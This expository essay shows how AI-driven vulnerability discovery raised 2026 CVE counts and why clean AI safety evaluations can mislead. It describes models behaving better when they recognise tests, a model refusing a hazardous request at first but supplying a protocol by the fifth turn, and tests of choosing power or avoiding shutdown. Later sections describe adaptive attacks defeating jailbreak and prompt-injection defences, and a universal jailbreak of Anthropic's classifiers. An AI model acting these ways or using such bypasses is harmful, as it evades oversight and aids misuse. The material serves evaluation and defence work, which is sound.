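*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total of CVEs passed 100,000 on 13 November, but the count varies by source. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives a count of 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck that afternoon and one of 97,664 from the website CVE.ICU the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

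Reports of vulnerabilities on GitHub rose fourfold between January and March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). The number of people submitting reports more than doubled, as did the number of projects they examined. No single person accounted for more than about 3% of the reports.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching, but there are other reasons for it too. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* finds that monthly counts had already begun to rise faster in October 2022. These slower trends are unlikely to explain a nearly sixfold rise in one year.

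The experiment has no control group, since nobody chose at random which libraries to leave unexamined. New code also introduces new flaws, so discoveries in old code are the most informative.

### A flaw that ordinary use would never reveal

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security. In 1998 its developers added a feature with a flaw that, for 27 years, would have let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the flaw made this possible.

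When one computer sends data to another, some pieces may go missing. The receiver can report which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD crashes if a single report closes the only gap on the list and also makes it add a new gap after that one, because it then tries to attach the new gap to the entry it has just deleted.

The numbers that label the data wrap around, like the digits on a car's odometer. An attacker can therefore trigger the crash by sending a report with a number so far out of range that OpenBSD wrongly treats it as both below one value and above a higher one. Ordinary traffic never contains such a number, so 27 years without a crash of this kind were almost no evidence that the code was sound.

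Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. One run, which cost under $50, found a flaw, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

The flaw did not get a CVE entry immediately, even after Anthropic had announced it and OpenBSD had fixed it. daily.dev's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing CVE count is still guesswork* describes a search by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck that found no CVE for it or for the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. Triggering the FFmpeg flaw required a single video frame with 65,536 separate slices, while real video uses a handful.

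### From suspected flaw to public advisory

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. On 22 May it published figures on how many of the suspected flaws had reached the public record.

The model suspected 23,019 flaws, and estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. The table follows that more serious group.

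| Step | Number | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|
| The model suspects a serious flaw | 6,202 | 23,019 suspected flaws of any severity |
| People assess it | 1,752 | the 6,202 |
| They find that it is real | 1,587 (90.6%) | the 1,752 |
| They agree that it is serious | 1,094 (62.4%) | the 1,752 |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers | 530 | a partly different group |
| The maintainers patch it | 75 (14%) | the 530 |
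| A public advisory appears | 65 (87%) | the 75 |

Some of the 530 reported flaws are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones. Some maintainers had asked for findings straight away, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked ones, 175 of which the model rated as serious. Dividing 65 by 1,094 would therefore give a meaningless figure.

If the flaws that people assessed were typical of the rest, the model had found about 3,900 real and serious flaws among the 6,202, and fewer than 2% of those 3,900 had both a patch and a public advisory by 22 May.

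Part of the delay was deliberate, since most of the 90-day waiting periods hadn't run out. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that came without an advisory. But maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. On average, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch.

Later figures cover flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97, or 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% (1,451 acknowledgements) in May to 71% in November.

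The projects without a report may still have flaws. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many more flaws than they have had time to report.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is much less impressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total. It also contrasts 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes and calls this "a staggering failure".

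That contrast is unfair. The 37,966 are suspected flaws, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of them to anyone, so the software's maintainers had no chance to fix those. The 217 come from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, while its summary gives 629 patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's figures against that summary and concluded that only part of the criticism is valid.

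Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the roughly 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as flaws that Anthropic itself had listed twice. VulnCheck treats them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Capture-recapture needs independent discoveries, so these duplicates can't show how many flaws remain.

VulnCheck has a stronger case about the word "confirmed". In November, Anthropic reported that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. That figure includes previously reported bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is normally unreachable. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable measure.

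Even patch counts leave out many fixes. Anthropic's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in the first month. KIberblick notes that when companies such as Microsoft or Cisco fix these quietly, the fixes don't appear in Anthropic's figures.

### Linux and curl

The Linux kernel had about 500 CVEs in each release from version 6.9 to 6.19. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that the number then rose to around 1,000 with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with 7.2. The kernel's maintainers used to receive two or three security reports a week, but in 2026 they received five to ten a day.

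The kernel team's broad definition of a security bug can't explain this rise, because the policy was already in place when the count was 500. The definition does affect how to interpret the new count, since most of the CVEs are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. Maintainers responded in part by deleting old drivers and the subsystem for ISDN, an early digital telephone standard, which together had accounted for dozens of CVEs. Deleting code that few people use is an easy way to remove flaws, including any that nobody has found yet.

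In early November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Epoch AI's count for all software barely grew, from 17,001 in October to 17,223 in November. The slowdown could mean that the easy flaws are running out, or that people can't process reports any faster.

Curl's code has already had years of careful attention. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer lists human reviews, outside audits, continuous fuzzing and several AI tools among its defences. The project also used to pay people who found flaws, but it stopped in February 2026, after a wave of AI-written reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened.

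The reports have since improved. They now come in large numbers and are mostly accurate about the code, though often wrong about whether a bug is a security problem. Several people may report the same bug because they use the same tools. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that leaves maintainers to check its reports. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports that the scanner sent to curl and found that the project had decided 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and not yet assessed nine.

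Stenberg has also noticed that new findings tend to be less serious. Over 90% of the reports curl received in recent years were below high severity. Since 26 October 2026 the project has therefore asked people to report minor flaws in public, where more volunteers can help.

The record 18 CVEs in curl's June release don't suggest that curl had got worse. Stenberg says of the 2026 discoveries in general that "these bugs already existed". Years of scrutiny had probably removed most of the serious flaws that current methods can find, and the new tools were finding the minor ones. A library with no CVEs and no such history of scrutiny may still have both serious and minor flaws.

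### How much the new findings matter

VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. The Next Web reports that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%) in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. Compared with the previous six months, the number of CVEs rose by 45%, but the number known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

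If most hidden flaws never harm anyone, a developer can reasonably worry less about a library that has a few but no reported ones. But the 1.3% is a minimum, because these statistics include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Attackers also take time to act. In the first half of 2026, the median delay between a CVE's publication and its exploitation was 80 days, so many of the year's CVEs were still too new to have been exploited.

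Later figures suggest that exploitation increased. VulnCheck logged 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year and 1,363 by mid-November. If the two figures count the same thing, the monthly rate more than doubled after June. Google's researchers, who use a narrower count, also found more exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 (141) than in all of 2025 (127).

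It is also unclear whether the new models are better at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But spending on searches had also risen sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws in an equally thorough search. In curl, which several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

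Epoch AI is right that the rise in CVEs doesn't show whether the cause was a better model or a bigger budget. But the difference hardly matters to someone interpreting a clean vulnerability record. In both cases, the flaws were already there and had gone unreported because nobody had made the effort to find them. If older models could have found them, the effort needed was even smaller than it seemed.

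Experts have examined Firefox for many years, as they have curl, but the results for Firefox were very different. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to nearly a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

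Mozilla then found and fixed another 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview. If all of these were already present during the first search, and that search covered the same code, the first search's *d* was at most 22/293, or about 8%. The second search may have had far more time and money, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models. But it shows that a search can find 22 flaws and miss most of those present.

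### Judging the scrutiny of a package

Download counts are the easiest figure to find, and they mostly measure exposure. A package registry counts a download each time a computer fetches a copy, and automated build systems may fetch the same library many times a day. Many people have a library only because another one depends on it, and they may not know its name.

WolfSSL, a cryptography library, runs on billions of devices and has a good reputation for security. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge certificates, for example to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Ordinary use hadn't revealed the flaw, presumably because the library works normally until someone presents a forged certificate. By November, Anthropic's list included more than a dozen CVEs for wolfSSL.

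Popularity may be a better sign of scrutiny now than it used to be. Anthropic chose its 1,000 projects because much of the internet depends on them, and other researchers have good reason to start with widely used code. A clean record since April 2026 is therefore somewhat more reassuring for a popular library than for an obscure one, provided there has been time to add newly found flaws to the catalogue.

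OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, examines a project's practices more directly. It runs automated checks on the project's code repository and combines the results into a score from 0 to 10. The checks include whether someone reviews changes before they are merged, whether the project has been active recently, whether it uses fuzzing, and whether it explains how to report a flaw.

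These checks are sensible, and they penalize projects that have been inactive for years. But most show only that a practice exists, not how well people carry it out. An approval from a colleague who glanced at a change for ten seconds can count as a review, while a careful programmer who works alone may score badly because they have no colleague to ask.

Carlini and colleagues unintentionally tested Scorecard's fuzzing check. They ran several models on roughly 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Projects in OSS-Fuzz pass the check. With one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Although not every crash is a vulnerability, fuzzing should raise a developer's estimate of *d* mainly for the flaws that fuzzers are good at finding.

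Scorecard also checks for known vulnerabilities that a project hasn't fixed, and gives full marks if there are none. A library that nobody has examined will therefore pass. A developer who uses the total score to decide how far to trust a library's clean record should leave this check out, because otherwise the clean record is partly counted as evidence for itself.

A dated account of what somebody examined, which tools they used, and what they found is much stronger evidence than either figure, especially if it also reports the mistakes. Stenberg's account of the Mythos scan of curl covered the false alarms as well as the one real flaw, which shows that the model had worked through the code and that somebody had checked its results.

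## AI evaluations that find nothing

An AI model's closest equivalent to such a dated account is its *system card*, in which the developer describes how it tested the model and what it found. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) accept a system card as an authority on which tests a developer says it ran, but not as independent evidence of how safe the model is compared with others. If the card reports "no concerning results", the reader also has to work out what the developer means by that.

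### Three meanings of "no concerning results"

A developer's report that an evaluation found no problems may mean that the model can't do something dangerous, that it didn't do it in the tests, or only that nobody looked for any problems.

A claim that a model cannot do something covers every user and every way of asking, so a single success refutes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes an example from OpenAI's safety framework, which lists "the model is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously" as one of its conditions for handling misaligned models.

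If a developer reports that a model refused all 500 requests for help with a weapon, the result covers only those 500 requests, and the model may still know how to help. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on their knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology and on how well they resist pressure to share it. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge score, but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for resistance and DeepSeek-V3 only 60.2. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused a hazardous request in the first round of a conversation but supplied a complete protocol by the fifth, so a test that stopped after one round would have recorded a refusal.

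A developer may also have found nothing concerning in, say, Swahili conversations because nobody tested the model in Swahili. The detection probability, *d*, is then zero, so the lack of findings shouldn't change anyone's view of how safe the model is in that language.

### The elicitation gap

A model can do at least what it does in a test, and a better test may show that it can do more. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, for example by giving it tools, clearer instructions, more time to reason or several attempts. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what the model does in a test and what it could do with a better set-up. If the set-up is weak, a test for a dangerous ability can miss it and make the model look safe.

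*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how much weaker testing conditions might lower a score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the problems with a strong set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades, including a weaker model and no tools, would together lower the score to about 10%. The estimate is rough, because six of the nine steps are interpolated and the other three each involve a change of model version.

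Gringras and Salahshoor's main work is an audit of academic studies, first posted in May 2026. They searched a database for papers on language models published since 2022 and found 112,303 candidates. An AI model then read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Where possible, they used Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to compare the best model each paper tested with the best one publicly available at the time.

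The median paper was 10.45 points behind. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about four points a year. The exact size of the gap is doubtful because only 18% of the papers available in full gave the date of the tests. For the rest, the estimate uses an assumed test date of 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

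The papers also omitted many details of the set-up. Some models can reason at length before answering, but only 21% of the full papers about such models stated whether this feature was switched on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, reported every setting that applied. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A doctor could easily read that AI can't diagnose some disease when only one older model, perhaps with its reasoning switched off, had failed to do so.

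Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the results would change with a better model or set-up. Papers with negative conclusions didn't lag further behind than papers with positive ones, which suggests that outdated models weren't the main reason for reports that AI fails.

The audit doesn't cover developers' own tests. Developers usually test their newest model, so the model's age isn't a problem, but the set-up still matters. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which describe how each company plans to manage the most severe risks. One of the 65 criteria was whether the developer justifies its elicitation as thorough enough to match what a realistic attacker could do. OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% each, and five developers scored zero.

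Seven of the 12 also scored 10% or less for explaining how they account for improvements made after a model's main training, such as further training on a narrow task or better tools. These improvements can make a clean test result out of date even if nobody releases a new model.

These scores grade written commitments, so a developer may test more or less carefully than its score suggests. But when one of the five reports a clean result, the framework gives readers little help in estimating *d*.

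### Filters outside the model

Companies often place filters between a model and its users, so even a thorough test run through a company's service evaluates the model and the filters together.

Jin and colleagues planned 298 five-round conversations with each model. For three Claude Opus models, 68% to 79% of turns came back empty. They infer that a filter outside the model blocked these replies. Their scoring treats an empty reply as a proper refusal and gives it nearly full marks, so they also calculated the scores in other ways.

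| Model | Empty replies count as refusals | Only conversations without empty replies | Entirely empty conversations score zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.9 | 69.4 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 28.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 23.7 |

Claude Opus 4 resisted much less well when its replies got through the filter. The two newer models did almost as well as before, but only 37 conversations with one and 57 with the other had no empty replies. Those conversations probably contained the least of what the filter blocks, so the scores may overstate how well the models resist. The last column shows a worst case rather than an estimate.

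The filter also changed the results for 200 single questions about hazardous topics. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer to 23% of them. It refused only 3.5% in words, and the replies to the other 19.5% were empty. Its expected harm is the lowest of the 12 models if the empty replies count as harmless, but higher than that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, if it would have answered those questions as it answered the others.

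Either figure can be the right one. People who use the filtered service get the filter's protection. But a company can change or switch off the filter, and some customers may reach the same model without it, so a buyer also needs to know how the model behaves on its own.

Another AI model judged the conversations in this study, and it was lenient. Three human experts rescored 50 of the conversations, and the AI judge's resistance scores were on average 23.8 points higher than theirs. The difference was 17 points for conversations the judge called safe and 40 for those it called unsafe. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models, not to measure how dangerous they are.

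A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users. Clean results then show only how it behaves in tests, and running more tests that it recognises adds little evidence of safety, as with a detector that cannot detect the failure.

### What a single run hides

Many evaluations ask a model each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined what this misses, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. At least one AI model failed each question during the exam's development, and at least three out of four people solved the original question in each family.

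The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, they succeeded with only 86% of families on average. The table compares one of these models with two weaker ones.

| Model | Questions right on one try | Families with all 16 answers right | Families with at least one of 16 right |
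|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

The third column is relevant to whether a model always behaves well, and a single try makes the model look better than it is. The last column matters more for testing whether a model is unable to do something dangerous, because a person who wants the answer can keep asking. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gets about three in ten questions wrong on one try, but it gets almost every question right at least once in 16 tries.

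The failures weren't spread evenly. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would have got all 16 right in about 70% of families, not 92.4%. Across the 18 models tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question can reveal only the intermittent failures, so a tester has to ask a different question to find the consistent ones.

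In one family of problems about the positions of objects, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 to one variant and 11 out of 324 to the other three. A tester who had written just one of those three would have seen wrong answers about 3% of the time and concluded that the models could handle this kind of problem.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, so their percentages don't show how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong. They also didn't test dangerous behaviour. They counted replies blocked by the provider's safety filter as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score for families from 67.4% to 63.0%. FUSE treats blocked replies the opposite way, so an overly cautious filter makes a model look worse in this exam and better in FUSE.

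### From 10,000 prompts to a billion

Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 prompts, chosen at random from the kind users will send, and gets no harmful replies. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures. If the test detects only half of all harmful replies, the number could be as high as 600,000.

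The true number may be far lower, or zero. But a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies has a 90% chance of not appearing in the test, and would appear about 10,000 times in a billion queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to get more information from a small test. A model's replies vary, so the same prompt may get a harmless reply on one try and a harmful one on the next. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the behaviour being tested for. Two prompts can both get harmless replies when tried once, even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

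Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that if *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, then −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to fall by roughly the same proportion each time *n* increases tenfold. They estimate that proportion from the ten worst prompts in the test and extend the trend to larger values of *n*.

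For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The forecast assumes that it keeps falling by a quarter each time the share of prompts falls tenfold.

| Number of prompts, *n* | −ln *Q*(*n*) | Probability for the worst prompt |
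|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 1 in 49 |

Even if the test produced no harmful replies, the developer now has reason to expect that some user will send a prompt that produces one fairly often. Tiny probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

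Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 50 could mean anything from 1 in 5 to 1 in 500. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

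Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller and more realistic experiment sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, varying the opening instructions from an imaginary business customer. When none of the instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, forecasts of that choice's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

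None of these experiments used a set of prompts more than a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the trend a thousand times further. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but real users find new uses for a model, and some change their approach when it refuses. If every prompt produces the behaviour zero times in several hundred samples, there is no trend to extend.

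### Model cards without risks

Most AI models don't have a system card. Their developers upload them to a site such as Hugging Face with, at best, a *model card*, which is usually a much shorter description. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected every model card on Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics.

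| | Number | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the site | 765,973 | 100% |
| Models with a card | 461,181 | 60% |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 | 8% |
| Cards that describe any risk | 9,668 | 1.3% |
| Cards left after removing copies | 2,672 | 0.3% |

Eighty-five percent of the sections on risks contained no real information, nearly always because the developer had left the site's template unchanged. Many other developers had copied a section from another card. Rao and colleagues suspect that copying often happens when someone adapts an existing model and reuses its documentation. The section then describes the original model, but the adaptation may have introduced new problems or removed a safeguard.

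These figures make the situation look worse than it is for a typical user, because many of the models are experiments that hardly anyone downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found content about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards, though it used a keyword search, which can also pick up headings with nothing useful beneath them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 varied cards and found that about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

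A card that lists no risks is therefore seldom evidence that anyone looked for them. Even developers who describe risks tend to leave some out. Malicious use makes up 4% of the risks they mention but more than 22% of the harms recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI caused harm.

### When a clean result carries weight

Developers can fairly reply that an untouched template is very different from months of testing by experts. If a skilled team gives a model good tools, plenty of time to reason and many attempts, and it still fails at a task, that is real evidence that it can't do it. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, a clean result lowers that chance to 4% when the test has a 90% chance of detecting the ability if it exists (*d* = 0.9), but only to 26% when a weak set-up reduces *d* to 0.2.

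Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting well before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete 60% of the steps in an attack, and it completes 10% in testing. Judging it safe would then be a mistake only if it could actually complete at least six times as many steps as it did in testing.

Whether a sixfold margin is enough depends on the set-up. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8.0% of families at its lowest reasoning setting and 44.7% at a high one. Changing that one setting made a more than fivefold difference, although requiring 16 right answers exaggerates small differences in ability. A sixfold margin might make up for testing with reasoning set too low, but probably not for a second mistake as well, such as leaving out a useful tool.

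The developers' reply is more convincing for claims that a model can't do something than for claims that it won't, because even a very good team can miss a failure that occurs once in a million responses. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, no developer set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards may fail, so a reader can't tell how many prompts without a failure the developer would consider enough.

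Readers also have to take much of the testing on trust. None of the 12 developers scored above 25% for having outsiders help design or check its tests of dangerous abilities, and all scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside testers publish. A developer could make its clean results more convincing by reporting how often the same testers, using the same methods, find behaviours deliberately planted in a model.

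## Red-teaming and the attacks nobody tried

If a model handles ordinary prompts without failing, that is some evidence that it will handle similar prompts from users. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep changing the prompt until one works. Developers prepare for such people by *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Red-teamers of AI models mostly look for *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

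### Attackers don't guess at random

A random guess opens a lock with four wheels of ten digits each one time in 10,000, so 3,000 failed guesses would not be surprising. But an attacker who can feel a click whenever a wheel is in the right position can solve each wheel separately, which takes at most 40 tries in total. If that attacker posts the combination online, anyone else can open the lock on the first try.

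An attacker who gets a hesitant or partial refusal from an AI model can keep the wording that produced it and change something else. Prompts that succeed also spread quickly on social media. If 5,000 jailbreak attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 3 in 5,000 with 95% confidence, but only for more attempts of the same kind. That bound doesn't apply to someone who has learned from those failures or thought of a new method. Once a working prompt is public, the success rate among people who copy it can be close to 100%, even though the model hasn't changed.

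The detection probability, *d*, therefore depends on the skills, time and access of the particular testers.

### Twelve defences that had looked almost unbroken

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences for language models. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material an AI system will read, such as an email. For most of the 12, the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Developers usually test such defences by replaying a fixed list of old attacks or briefly running a general-purpose attack program.

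Nasr and colleagues used *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker adjusts to each defence. Their programs repeatedly generated prompts, scored how well each worked and used the scores to write better ones. One program trained a language model to write attacks, and another altered the most successful prompts and selected among the results. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition.

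| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds specially optimised instructions | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | The same | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | The same | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Puts a separate filter around the model | Over 90% |
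| PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives the model a hidden test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

With a fixed list of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The attackers had large advantages. They could use a lot of computing power, and when they attacked the filters, their program received each filter's confidence score, which is much more information than most real attackers would get. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources it would take. They accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the earlier figures of 1% and 2% are no better a guide to what a determined attacker could do, because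 nobody had adapted those attacks to the defence.

When Nasr and colleagues compared the search program with people, the program succeeded in 69% of cases and the people succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people, because there were hundreds of them and only one had to succeed for a case to count. Even so, a developer who had used only the search program would have recorded no break in about three in ten cases, all of which people could break.

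### Thousands of hours, then a public challenge

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check both what users send to a model and what the model replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype by looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that defeats the safeguard on nearly every question in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

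The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so it was not a practical product. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that Anthropic later updated, reports that nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

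| | Invited testers | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the filters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | "A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet" |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| People | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The 339 people in the last column had more than 300,000 chats with the system. In total, 13,960 users tried the challenge, and they had more than 800,000 chats and spent over 10,000 hours on it.

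More scrutiny only partly explains the different result. The questions had changed, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the model and filters were the same. Participants in the challenge could also have an automated grader check each answer, while most of the invited testers got feedback once and had one more try. So the challenge doesn't show that the prototype had the same weakness.

The earlier test also doesn't show that the prototype was stronger. If people find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, and each hour offers the same independent chance, they would still have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. If the average is once every 10,000 hours, that chance is 62%. These percentages are rough because real attackers learn as they go, but thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak are not strong evidence that the next few thousand will pass without one.

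A finding of "no universal jailbreak" also leaves out partial successes. Willison objected that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps, and the invited testers had found several. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and nine reached that level on more than six of the ten questions.

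Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a beginner would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. In a simplified model, they give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps is 0.6%. This is a good reason to worry less about beginners, but a trained chemist might need help with just one step, and in this model would have a 60% chance of getting it.

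One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Because of a programming error, users could receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the filter had flagged a reply as harmful. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the filters, since the error was in the software around them. They concluded that red-teamers should test that software too, which is sensible because an attacker can use the extra text wherever the error occurs.

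### Drawing a grid of what was tried

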